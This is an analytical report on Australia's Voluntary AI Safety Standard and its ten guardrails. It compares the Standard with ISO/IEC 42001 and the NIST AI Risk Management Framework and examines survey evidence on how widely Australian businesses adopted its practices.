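# Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard and the Guidance for AI Adoption

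## What the Voluntary AI Safety Standard asked of organisations

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard set out ten guidelines, called guardrails, for Australian organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. The National AI Centre, part of the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources, issued it on 5 September 2024. It had no legal force. In October 2025 the centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices in a shorter document, the Guidance for AI Adoption. The department now marks the Standard as "no longer in use" and refers readers to the centre's *Essential AI practices*.

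The Standard came out of a public consultation on "safe and responsible AI" that the government held between 1 June and 4 August 2023. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published in January 2024, reported broad agreement among submitters that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough where a system could cause harm. In that response, the government undertook to consider binding rules for high-risk uses and, in the meantime, to work with industry on a voluntary standard.

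The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) credits three partners with much of the expertise behind it: Data61 (the data science arm of the national science agency, CSIRO), the Human Technology Institute and the Gradient Institute. Industry associations, the consumer group Choice and the Australian Institute of Company Directors advised during drafting, and reviewers included the competition regulator and the eSafety Commissioner. On the day the Standard was released, the department also opened consultation on a second set of ten guardrails that would be legally binding on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The Gradient Institute contributed to both the Standard and the mandatory guardrails paper, according to its *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*.

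### Deployers and developers

The Standard defines a deployer as any person or organisation that uses an AI system to provide a product or service, whether to customers or internally. A developer designs, builds, tests or supplies AI models or components. For example, a bank that licenses a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and the firm that trained the model is the developer. A manufacturer that builds and uses its own AI safety software is both a developer and a deployer.

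The guardrails apply to both developers and deployers, but the first version concentrates on deployers. They make up most of the Australian businesses that use AI, and the centre heard in consultation that they needed guidance most. It put off the more complex advice for developers to the next version. Focusing on deployers created a difficulty, because they usually buy systems they cannot inspect, and much of what the guardrails call for depends on information that only the developer has.

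### What "voluntary" meant

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources created no new legal duties with the Standard, so an organisation could ignore it without breaking any law. There was no regulator, penalty, certificate or register of adopters, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The Standard nevertheless says that organisations "must" have appropriate privacy and cybersecurity measures, "must" give people a way to challenge decisions, and "must" keep records showing that they comply. The sensible reading is that an organisation must do these things if it wants to say truthfully that it follows the Standard. Complete adoption means following all ten guardrails, with no reduced set for small firms.

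Some of the Standard's requirements overlap with laws that already applied, and the Standard includes a table of these laws. Privacy law requires reasonable steps to protect personal information. Consumer law prohibits misleading conduct, which can include failing to disclose the use of AI. Discrimination law may apply when a system's outputs disadvantage people because of their race, disability or another protected attribute, and an organisation that fails to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm may be liable in negligence. Company directors have to understand the risks and laws that bear on their use of AI. In one of the Standard's examples, the Federal Court ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay $44.7 million, without needing an AI-specific law. Trivago had promised to help people find the best deal, but its ranking algorithm gave weight to the fees that booking sites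 paid.

As a government list of sensible precautions, the Standard could conceivably influence what a court regards as reasonable care, but nothing in its text gives it that role.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources overstated the legal value of compliance in one place. The landing page for its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) assures businesses that if they comply with the Standard "they will also comply with international laws". The Standard itself supports a much weaker claim. It aligns with two voluntary frameworks, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the US NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and warns that organisations may separately have to comply with foreign law.

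### Why adopt it

The department first argued for consistency. It wrote that good practice existed in Australia, but approaches differed so much that organisations were unsure what to do. It also gave commercial reasons: a competitive advantage, fewer reputational and financial risks, more public trust, and easier trade with countries that hold similar expectations. It supported these with a projection that AI and automation could add $170 billion to $600 billion to GDP. The same list includes protecting people and communities from harm, and elsewhere the Voluntary AI Safety Standard describes people's safety and rights as the main purpose.

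The other argument for adopting the Standard early was that it set expectations for what future legislation might look like, so early adopters would have less to change later. MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI* advised organisations to start aligning their practices with the voluntary guidelines ahead of regulation. The strength of this incentive depended on how likely a law seemed, and the Standard's copyright page stated that the publication did not commit the government to any particular course of action. A year later, the Guidance cast doubt on the mandatory guardrails, as White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance* observed. Neely's (2026) *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* reports that the government now intends to legislate standards in early 2027, starting instead with large data centres and the training of frontier models.

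The department set no measure for any of these purposes. It gave no target for how many organisations should adopt the guardrails and named no indicator of whether harm had fallen.

### The ten guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed 116 numbered requirements under the standard's ten headings. Organisation-level requirements call for a policy or process that covers all of an organisation's AI, while system-level requirements apply separately to each system or use. A company with twenty AI tools would write one risk policy and twenty risk assessments, including assessments of the tools it bought from others. The work therefore grows with the number of systems, and most of it is documentation.

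The department told organisations to start with guardrail 1, which covers accountability. It has 21 requirements, more than any other guardrail. Leaders appoint an owner for AI use but cannot delegate or outsource their accountability. They write an AI strategy and a plan for complying with regulation, find out what training staff need, and give staff a way to raise concerns. Organisations need new policies only where existing ones, such as those on privacy or information security, leave gaps.

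The second guardrail covers risk management. An organisation decides how much AI risk it will tolerate and which uses it will rule out. Then it assesses each system for a specific, documented use, considers unintended uses, puts controls in place, and checks afterwards that they worked. It repeats the assessment periodically and whenever the system or its use changes significantly. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard singles out the risk of relying too heavily on a system's outputs, which tends to grow as people get used to the system.

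Under guardrail 3, on data and security, the organisation adapts its privacy and cybersecurity practices to AI. For each system, it records where the training and test data came from and what rights it has to use them. It also documents how it applies the Australian Privacy Principles and the Essential Eight, a government model for cybersecurity. If data come from or concern First Nations communities, the organisation should respect those communities' right to govern how the data are used.

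Guardrail 4, the most technical, asks an organisation to write acceptance criteria, which are measurable conditions a system has to meet before deployment. The organisation tests the system against them with data that was not used in training, and the accountable person authorises deployment only if the system meets them all. For general-purpose systems such as chatbots, testing includes red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The organisation continues to monitor the system after launch. It decides for itself whether the risk warrants regular audits, and if so, someone other than the development team should lead them.

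Under guardrail 5, which covers human oversight, the organisation assigns each system an accountable person who has the competence, tools and authority to intervene. Before launch, it writes down what it will monitor and when a human should step in, and it trains both the users and the operators.

Guardrails 6 and 7 concern the people affected by AI systems. Under guardrail 6, the organisation tells them when they are dealing with an AI system or when one contributes to a decision about them. It also labels or watermarks AI-generated content where stakeholders expect this, and prefers more explainable systems where it can. Under guardrail 7, the organisation sets up and publicises a process for complaints and requests for remedy, puts a named person in charge, and reviews the challenges it receives.

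Guardrail 8 asks developers and deployers to share information with each other. Developers describe a system's capabilities, limitations, test results, known risks and known biases. Deployers tell developers how they expect to use the system and report faults, incidents and unexpected bias. The wording is weaker for developers, even though they know more about the system. Deployers "are required to share" their information, whereas developers "should supply" as much as possible while protecting commercial secrets.

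Guardrail 9 covers record-keeping. The organisation maintains an inventory of every AI system, listing each system's purpose, data, limitations, risks, test results and review dates, and the people accountable for it. These records are meant to let third parties assess compliance, although the Standard does not appoint anyone to do so.

The last guardrail is stakeholder engagement. It asks an organisation to identify the groups its AI may affect, ask what they need, and support marginalised groups so that they can give useful feedback. The organisation also reviews each point where a system interacts with a person or influences a decision about one, and carries out an impact assessment wherever it finds potential for harm. It looks for unwanted bias and checks accessibility. Although this guardrail is listed last, the work comes early because the risk assessment under guardrail 2 starts from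 what stakeholders report.

### Contracts with suppliers

All ten guardrails except the first come with advice on procurement. This advice asks deployers to find out how their supplier manages risk and data, agree on who will monitor the system and who will fix faults, settle how to handle contested outcomes, and in most cases write the result into the contract. The guardrails are voluntary, but once one becomes a contract term, the buyer and supplier can enforce it against each other. The Standard could therefore reach developers who had never chosen to adopt it.

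How often it would do so depends on the organisation's bargaining power. A hospital group or a bank can probably get test results from a software vendor, but a shop with a monthly chatbot subscription mostly accepts the vendor's terms.

### The mandatory guardrails proposal

The companion document, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), contained ten guardrails for developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings. Whether a setting was high-risk would depend on factors including the possible effects on people's rights, health, safety and legal position, and how severe and widespread those effects were. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count, but software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not. The department also proposed to cover all general-purpose models, reasoning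 that nobody can foresee all their uses. It offered three legal routes: amending existing laws sector by sector, passing framework legislation, or passing a single AI Act for the whole economy. Consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) counted 275 published submissions by 17 October.

The first nine headings of the proposed mandatory guardrails match those of the Standard almost word for word. The tenth mandatory guardrail was conformity assessment, a check by the organisation or an outside body that a system meets the stated requirements, leading to certification. The Standard has stakeholder engagement in its place. It expected conformity assessments to come later and presented record-keeping and testing as preparation for them. The department called early engagement with stakeholders critical to making the mandatory guardrails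 work, but did not give it a separate guardrail.

The two texts also differ in strength under their shared headings. The title of guardrail 1 includes the word "publish" in both, but none of the Standard's 21 requirements under that title calls for publication. The mandatory version would have required organisations to make their accountability processes public. Under guardrail 3, data sources "must be disclosed" in the mandatory version, while the Standard requires organisations to report on them to stakeholders "where appropriate". An organisation that followed the Standard in full could still have needed to do more to comply with the mandatory version.

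### EcoRetail decides against facial recognition

The Standard ends with four fictional cases. In one, EcoRetail, a chain of 15 shops, considers a facial recognition system that its vendor says will identify known shoplifters and help protect staff. The vendor quotes 99% accuracy. EcoRetail expects about 300 people a day across all its shops, so an error rate of 1 in 100 means about 3 people are misidentified each day, or roughly 1,100 a year if the shops open every day.

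Then the company consults its staff, as guardrail 10 recommends. Staff ask whether the 99% accuracy holds for everyone, and learn that it falls to 95% for particular racial groups, or 5 errors in 100 instead of 1. If a fifth of the day's visitors, 60 people, belonged to those groups, all 3 expected errors could fall on them and overall accuracy would still be 99%. The vendor cannot show how representative its data are or what it has done about bias. Staff sometimes worry about their safety, but they do not think the benefit justifies the surveillance. EcoRetail also doubts that a sign at the door amounts to informed consent, and it decides not to install the system.

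The guardrails helped here, because a question from staff brought out a number that the vendor's headline figure had obscured. But no guardrail prohibits facial recognition in shops. EcoRetail refused the system because it did not fit the company's strategic goals, appetite for risk or view of its legal obligations, and the example describes a brand "heavily tied to advancing social good". A retailer with a greater tolerance for risk could follow and document the same steps and still install the cameras.

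### ManufaxCo tests a hazard detector

Under guardrail 4, each acceptance criterion should be specific, objective and verifiable, and should link to at least one potential harm. The organisation also records why it considers the threshold adequate. The Standard illustrates acceptance criteria with the example of ManufaxCo, a manufacturer that has built a system called SafeZone. The system monitors factory camera footage for spills, obstructions and people in unsafe areas, and also takes spoken commands.

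| Possible harm | Acceptance criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SafeZone misses a hazard and someone gets hurt | Recall above 0.9 | Staff simulate different types of hazard |
| False alarms stop work for no reason | False discovery rate below 0.3 | A small pilot on real operations, under full human oversight |
| A blocked camera leaves an area unwatched | An alarm if something significantly obstructs the view for more than 20 seconds | Testers obstruct cameras or make them fail |
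| Workers with some accents get less protection | At least 90% accuracy across accents and dialects | Trials of voice control in various working conditions |

Recall is the share of real hazards that the system catches. Out of 100 hazards, SafeZone has to catch at least 91, because catching 90 gives a recall of exactly 0.9, which is not above the threshold. The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are false. With 91 hazards caught and 38 false alarms, the rate is 38 out of 129, or about 29.5%. One more false alarm would bring the rate to exactly 30%, and the system would fail.

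The second threshold becomes harder to meet as a factory gets safer. If only 10 hazards occur during the pilot, SafeZone must catch all 10 and may raise no more than 4 false alarms, however many hours it has been monitoring. In the example, the false alarm rate fails first. Developers trace the problem to differences between the training data and the pilot plant, such as lighting, camera angles and wall colours, and retest with new data. ManufaxCo learns of the trouble with accents from workers' complaints and switches to another supplier's voice model.

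The method turns a vague concern into a result that someone can check, but it does not determine where the threshold should be. A recall of 0.91 still misses 9 in 100 hazards. ManufaxCo both chose and approved this number, and the example gives no justification for accepting it, although guardrail 4 calls for one.

After deployment, SafeZone meets all its criteria and accidents fall noticeably. Then the warehouses start using new types of machinery and materials. SafeZone does not recognise the new hazards, and there are several near misses before the developers retrain it. The earlier recall figure had covered only the kinds of hazard that ManufaxCo simulated.

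## How closely the Standard followed ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources took much of the Standard's content from other documents, mainly the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and, to a lesser degree, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It said that the Standard "draws on and is aligned with" international standards, and that each requirement includes references to show how. Allens (2024), a law firm, repeated the claim about references. The department printed the references as endnotes, so anyone can check this claim.

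### ISO/IEC 42001

A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) drafted *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). It sets requirements for organisations rather than AI products. The requirements cover an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The clause numbers and titles match those in ISO's management-system standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its existing system.

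The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation decides which of its activities the management system will cover and whose interests matter (clause 4), and top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). The organisation then sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the risks and plans how to treat them (clause 6). It provides people, training and documents (clause 7) and carries out its plans (clause 8). It measures the results, audits itself and reports to top management (clause 9), and it corrects what went wrong (clause 10).

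Annex A adds 38 controls, or measures for managing risk, such as recording where data came from. An organisation does not have to use them all. It compares its own controls with the annex to check that it has not missed any it needs, then writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies each control it includes or leaves out. It does have to implement the clauses if it wants a certificate, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* points out.

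### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) contains no certification scheme. It consists mainly of 72 short statements of what good risk management achieves, grouped under four functions:

- Govern (19 statements) covers policies, accountability, training and culture across the organisation.
- Map (18) establishes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. At the end of this work the organisation should know enough for an initial decision on whether to go ahead.
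- Measure (22) covers testing and monitoring, including for safety, security, privacy and bias.
- Manage (13) covers what to do about the risks, from setting priorities to handling incidents and switching a system off.

NIST lets users select the actions that suit their needs and resources, and wrote that these actions are not a checklist. It declined to set a level of acceptable risk. The framework and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap, and a note in the ISO text refers readers to NIST for a description of the roles in an AI system's life cycle.

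### What "aligned" can mean

The department's word could describe at least four relations between the Standard and ISO/IEC 42001. The Standard could adapt ideas from ISO/IEC 42001. Its requirements could match particular ISO clauses, so that meeting one would mean meeting the other. It could cover every clause of ISO/IEC 42001. Or following the Standard could be enough to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, so that an auditor would grant a certificate. One of these relations can hold without the others. For example, a company could assess its risks exactly as ISO/IEC 42001 requires and still fail certification because top management never reviewed the management system.

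Endnotes are good evidence that the Standard drew on a source, but weak evidence of anything more. They only point from guardrail to source, so a reader who starts from an ISO clause cannot use them to look up whether the Standard covers it. A crosswalk, which is a table that matches the clauses of two documents, would allow this.

### Counting the endnotes

The guardrails have 83 endnotes, numbered 10 to 92. Of these, 66 cite ISO/IEC 42001 and 7 cite the NIST framework, including 3 that cite both. The remaining 13 cite only other sources, such as Australian privacy guidance and procurement advice from the World Economic Forum.

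However, the claim was about requirements, and 42 of the 116 requirements have no endnote. In the table below, a requirement that cites both frameworks counts in both of the last two columns.

| Guardrail | Requirements | With an endnote | Citing ISO/IEC 42001 | Citing NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | 21 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| 2. Risk management | 12 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 3. Data and security | 14 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
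| 4. Testing and monitoring | 15 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| 5. Human oversight | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6. Informing people | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7. Challenges | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 8. Supply chain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Records | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10. Stakeholders and fairness | 16 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 116 | 74 | 64 | 7 |

A few of the 42 requirements have another kind of reference. Two mention the Online Safety Act, and the introduction to part 10.4, on fairness in individual systems, recommends an ISO report on bias. Even counting these, more than 30 requirements have no reference at all, so the department's claim was wrong as stated.

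The gaps are largest in guardrail 8 and in the two parts of guardrail 10 on diversity, inclusion and fairness. The department could have cited ISO/IEC 42001's control on dividing responsibilities among suppliers and customers, and NIST's statements on third-party risk and on evaluating bias, but it did not. The gaps therefore do not show that the department invented this material.

Some of the department's notes cite the wrong provisions. Two cite clause 4.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, which does not exist. The note on risk tolerance cites Map 1.6 of the NIST framework, which covers system requirements, instead of Map 1.5. The note on the requirement to assign oversight of third-party systems cites clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, on corrective action, but the department probably meant control A.10.2, on allocating responsibilities. These errors do not change what an organisation should do under the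 Standard, but they would mislead someone using the notes to prepare for certification.

The notes cite 20 of the 24 main ISO clauses and 21 of the 38 controls, but only 7 of NIST's 72 statements. A clause can closely match the Standard without being cited. For example, the department never cited clause 5.3, under which top management assigns roles and authority, but requirement 1.1.1 is nearly the same. The Standard has no real equivalent, however, to clause 9.3, which covers top management's review of the whole system.

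### Three requirements and their sources

The endnote for requirement 2.2.1, which covers the risk assessment of each AI system, cites three parts of ISO/IEC 42001. Under 6.1.1, the organisation sets its risk criteria and considers the system's setting and intended use. Under 6.1.2, it defines a method for judging the consequences for itself, individuals and society, and compares the results with its criteria. Under 8.2, it carries out the assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur.

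The Standard and ISO/IEC 42001 match closely here, but each is stricter in some respect. A note to ISO clause 6.1.1 lets organisations consider the uses of their systems in groups, so a certified company with twenty AI tools might have only a handful of assessments where the Standard calls for twenty. The ISO method must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated, and the Standard has no such quality requirement.

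The department made requirement 4.3.3, on approval before deployment, a good deal stricter than its only source, NIST's Manage 1.1. Under Manage 1.1, someone determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST does not specify who decides or require the system to pass every test. A manager who weighed one failed test and launched the system anyway could still satisfy Manage 1.1. Guardrail 4 would not allow that launch, and only the person accountable for the system could authorise deployment.

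Requirement 3.1.6 calls for a process that helps teams apply the Essential Eight to AI systems. It cites the Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency that publishes this general cybersecurity model. The citation fits the department's promise to reference "international and local standards", but it doesn't make the Standard more consistent internationally. Four more requirements cite only Australian sources: one on the Essential Eight, two on the Australian Privacy Principles and one on reporting data breaches.

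### From a certificate to the Standard, and back

An organisation with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have done much of the work the Standard requires, but it would need to check what its certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set the boundaries of its management system, and these can exclude whole divisions, but the Standard requires an inventory of every AI system in the organisation.

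It would also have to look again at any controls it had excluded, and at several points where the Standard is more specific:

- People affected by an AI system need a way to challenge its use and ask for a remedy. The nearest ISO control requires a way to report adverse impacts.
- The organisation has to disclose the use of AI to people affected by a decision, who may never have used the system themselves.
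- Tests have to use data kept out of training and, for general-purpose systems, include red teaming.
- The organisation needs goals for diversity and inclusion, as well as the Australian privacy, cybersecurity and Indigenous data practices.

A well-run certified company may already do many of these things because its own risk assessment led it to them, but the certificate alone would not prove that it does.

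An organisation that had followed only the Standard would have useful records for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, including risk criteria, impact assessments and test reports. It would still lack a statement of applicability. It would also need regular internal audits of its management system, because the optional audits under guardrail 4 cover only individual AI systems. Top management would have to start reviewing the management system at planned intervals, using audit results and trends in failures. The organisation would need a plan for telling users about incidents, or a reason for leaving that control out, and would have to determine whether climate change is relevant to its management system. An outside auditor would then have to examine all of this before the organisation could be certified.

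### The trade argument

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources justified alignment by describing Australia as "an open, trading economy". It wanted to help Australian organisations that operate abroad by bringing local practice closer to what other countries expect. It also wanted to avoid making Australia harder for foreign organisations to work in than other markets.

ISO/IEC 42001 was a sensible model for the Standard. India adopted the text unchanged in July 2024, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a European edition. A foreign company that already used the ISO text would find most of the Standard familiar and would not need to build a second management system for Australia.

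Australian exporters gained less from the alignment. Nobody certified compliance with the Standard, so an overseas customer would have had to rely on the exporter's own claim. Such a customer might recognise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and following the Standard would have helped an exporter prepare for one. The department did not estimate the costs that alignment would save either group.

Baker McKenzie's *Australia* reports that the guardrails were also meant to align with developments in the EU, Canada and the UK. But the guardrails' endnotes cite no EU or Canadian text, and their only British source is a set of government guidelines on buying AI.

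To stay aligned, the Standard must also be updated as the documents it follows change. ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025) explains that standards bodies regularly decide whether to revise, confirm or withdraw what they publish. NIST expects to hold a formal review of its framework by 2028. The department tied its notes to the 2023 editions and promised that future versions of the Standard would reflect international changes.

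### Procedures and outcomes

A company can satisfy a management-system standard and still run an AI system that treats people badly. Auditors check that the company has assessed its risks, chosen controls and reviewed them, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 makes only limited claims about what conformity proves. Its introduction says that a conforming organisation can produce evidence of its responsibility and accountability, and a note to its definitions says that controls may not have the intended effect.

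In ISO/IEC 42001, "performance" covers the results of using AI systems as well as the running of the management system. Organisations must monitor whether their controls work and consider corrective action if they do not. A standard meant for every industry could hardly set a single error rate for uses as different as mortgage decisions and forklifts. NIST similarly calls acceptable risk "highly contextual".

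The reply succeeds only in part, because the organisation chooses which results count, and clause 6.2 requires its objectives to be measurable only "if practicable". Guardrail 4 is more demanding than its ISO sources here, because it includes measurable acceptance criteria and written justifications. An outsider who obtained a justification could dispute the number it supports, although the Standard does not require anyone to publish the justification.

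The department could not have found evidence in the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 that organisations that work this way cause less harm. In 2023 NIST left the evaluation of its framework's effectiveness to future work, including how to measure real improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements but contains no data on their effects.

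## How widely businesses took up the Standard's practices

A business can know about the Standard, agree with its aims, carry out some of its recommended practices, or adopt all ten guardrails, and doing one of these does not always mean doing the others. For example, a bank may have tested its models for years without having heard of the Standard, and a retailer may endorse fairness in AI but never check a system for bias.

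Researchers have measured whether businesses agree with the Standard's practices and follow them, but not how many businesses know of the Standard or have adopted it in full. The government kept no register of adopters and does not appear to have published an evaluation of uptake. The main evidence is the Responsible AI Index, a survey by the research firm Fifth Quadrant that the National AI Centre sponsored in 2024 and 2025.

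### A baseline from before the Standard

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) surveyed 413 executive decision-makers between 11 March and 22 April 2024, using a 15-minute online questionnaire. All worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. The mean score was 44 out of 100. The department released the Standard more than four months after the survey closed, so these results can serve as a baseline but cannot measure uptake.

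The only data in the report's chapter titled "Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard" are about ISO/IEC 42001. Of all respondents, 68% had heard of the ISO standard, and 66% of those intended to implement it in every business function that used AI. The rest of the chapter lists benefits of adopting the Australian Standard, with no data to support them. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) treats the ISO answers as a sign of readiness for the Australian Standard. That was a reasonable guess, since the department took so much from ISO/IEC 42001, but businesses don't always do what they intend. A year later, only about a third of respondents said they had the ISO standard in place.

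### How the score works

Fifth Quadrant asked about 38 practices in 2024 and 45 in 2025, when it revised the questionnaire to follow the ten guardrails. An organisation gets two points for a practice it has implemented, one for a practice it plans to implement and none otherwise. Fifth Quadrant sorts the practices into five dimensions, such as fairness and transparency, and rescales the score for each dimension to a maximum of 20 points.

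Because plans earn half marks, an organisation that planned every practice and had carried out none would score 50, enough for the second-highest of the four maturity groups, which Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing". The scores therefore overstate how much organisations have done. In 2024 the average organisation had implemented 12 of the 38 practices, or 32%. The rates published for 2025 add up to about 14 of 45, also 32%.

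### The 2025 results

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) draws on a survey of 418 AI decision-makers between 2 April and 5 May 2025, seven to eight months after the Standard came out. The mean score was 43.

| Group and score | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Average practices implemented in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging (0–24) | 16% | 17% | 4–5 |
| Developing (25–49) | 48% | 48% | 11–12 |
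| Implementing (50–69) | 28% | 23% | 18–19 |
| Leading (70–100) | 8% | 12% | 32–33 |

The growth of the Leading group is weak evidence of progress, although Fifth Quadrant considers the index trackable between the two years. The seven extra practices changed how many points each practice earned. In the dimension on explainability and contestability, which grew from five practices to six, each practice was worth 3.3 points instead of 4. A company could therefore move up or down the index without changing its practices. The Leading group is also small, with 33 organisations in 2024 and 50 in 2025. A difference of that size would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance even if both samples had been random, and Fifth Quadrant instead recruited through an online business panel.

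The 2025 questionnaire also asked which AI standards or guidelines an organisation had "in place", and about a third of respondents chose the Standard. (The chart's labels give 33%, but its caption fits a neighbouring row of 36%.) This is the closest thing to an adoption figure, but it almost certainly overstates full adoption. Based on the figures for each group, at least three quarters of the organisations that chose the Standard scored below 70, so they had not implemented every practice on a list designed to follow the guardrails. Organisations could have a standard or guideline "in place" without implementing many practices. In the Emerging group, 81% had at least one, although these organisations had implemented only four or five practices on average.

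That third is also a share of only those organisations that already used AI or were introducing it. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* reports that 22% of medium-sized businesses and 35% of large ones used AI. If a third of those users had the Standard in place, they would make up about 7% of all medium-sized businesses and 12% of all large ones.

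### Which practices organisations carried out

Practices that Fifth Quadrant described in the same way in both years allow a better comparison than the total scores.

| Practice | Guardrail | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented how AI was developed | 9 | 49% | 49% |
| Told staff, customers and others about AI use | 6 | 46% | 41% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 10 | 35% | 41% |
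| Used tools that help to reduce bias | 10 | 28% | 39% |
| Set up an AI risk or governance committee | 1 | 26% | 33% |
| Set up recourse for members of the public | 7 | 30% | 30% |
| Assigned clear roles for responsible AI | 1 | 27% | 25% |
| Required training for developers and deployers | 10 | 29% | 24% |
| Put in controls suited to autonomous systems | 5 | 23% | 23% |
| Assessed vendors' performance claims | 8 | 18% | 21% |

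With samples this size, a change of less than about six or seven points could easily be due to chance. In this table, only the bias tools and the committees clearly became more common.

In 2025, the average adoption rate for the practices under each guardrail ranged from 39% for record-keeping to 26% for sharing information along the supply chain. The low supply-chain rate matters because most organisations buy their AI. In the same survey, 67% used systems from outside vendors and 21% had assessed a vendor's claims, so more than two thirds of those using vendor systems had not done so.

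Larger organisations did modestly better. Those with 20 to 99 employees scored 40 on average and had implemented 13 practices, while those with 1,000 or more scored 47 and had implemented 16. The largest organisations were more than twice as likely to be in the Leading group, at 21% against 9%. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) concluded that smaller companies needed other ways to implement the Standard. Fifth Quadrant did not survey businesses with fewer than 20 employees, though the Standard was meant for them too.

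These rates don't measure how thoroughly organisations carried out the practices. Fifth Quadrant asked each organisation whether it had "done any of the following", but didn't ask about each AI tool separately. A company that had tested only one of its twenty tools could truthfully answer yes, although the Standard calls for testing each one.

### The 78% and 29% figures

On the day the Standard came out, the industry minister, Ed Husic, announced in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* that 78% of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but that they were right only 29% of the time. He attributed the figures to the Responsible AI Index 2024, as did a law firm's note that month. The government has since attributed them to the 2025 Index, but the correct source is the 2024 report, and the 2025 report does not contain this comparison.

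Husic also misdescribed the figures, which are averages rather than shares of businesses. Fifth Quadrant asked respondents whether they agreed with eight statements about their own AI, one for each of the department's earlier, voluntary AI Ethics Principles. Agreement ranged from 69% on fairness to 84% on privacy and security, and averaged 78%. Fifth Quadrant then picked one practice as an example for each principle. Between 22% and 37% of organisations had implemented each practice, with an average of 29%. Nobody checked whether any individual business's view of itself was correct.

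Some of the pairs match poorly. For privacy and security, the statement was that the organisation's AI systems comply with the relevant regulations, and the practice was having reported security vulnerabilities. A company that complied and had found no vulnerabilities could consistently agree with the statement and answer no to the practice. The pair on contestability is more informative. There, 73% agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge their AI, but only 30% had set up recourse for members of the public harmed by a system.

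The 2025 edition also shows a gap between the share of organisations that rated their performance at 8 or more out of 10 and the share that had implemented a related practice. Fifth Quadrant found the widest gap in human oversight, where 58% were highly confident but 23% had controls suited to autonomous systems. However, 37% had set up ways for a human to intervene in AI decisions, which is closer to the subject of the confidence question. Comparing confidence with that practice narrows the gap from 35 percentage points to 21. Organisations probably rate themselves too highly, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which practice is compared.

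Fifth Quadrant had found a similar gap before the Standard existed. CSIRO's report *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* cites an earlier edition of the Index, in which 82% of businesses believed they practised AI responsibly but fewer than 24% had measures in place to ensure it.

### Evidence from 2026

Alongside the 2025 Index, Fifth Quadrant built an online self-assessment tool, also sponsored by the National AI Centre. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports a mean score of 44 for the nearly 250 organisations that completed the self-assessment. Fifth Quadrant took the closeness to 43 as a sign that this is a fair national figure.

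That inference is weak, because the two sets of organisations look quite different apart from the mean. Among users of the tool, 31% were in the Emerging group and 21% in the Leading group, compared with 17% and 12% in the 2025 Index. Of the tool's users, 53% had engaged their business leaders on responsible AI, against 28% in the Index. These organisations chose to take the assessment, some presumably because they already cared about the subject and others because they worried about how little they had done. Businesses that had never thought about it are likely to be missing from the tool's results.

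Adoption within the group varied by practice. While 45% of organisations had a governance committee, only 20% had robust processes to detect problems such as model drift, in which changing conditions erode a system's performance, as with ManufaxCo's hazard detector. Another 34% planned to monitor for drift, and these plans earned them points in the score. Members of the public had recourse at 21% of organisations, and 17% had oversight suited to autonomous systems.

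For smaller businesses, the best source is a monthly survey that Fifth Quadrant runs for the National AI Centre, with at least 400 owners and decision-makers in each round. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin 2026) reports that 43% of small and medium-sized firms had adopted AI to some extent between December 2025 and February 2026, down slightly from 45% in the previous quarter. The most common safeguard was checking AI outputs before they affected customers, which about half of the firms using AI did. Far fewer told customers about AI or gave them a formal way to raise concerns, which correspond to guardrails 6 and 7. The report gives no percentages for these two practices.

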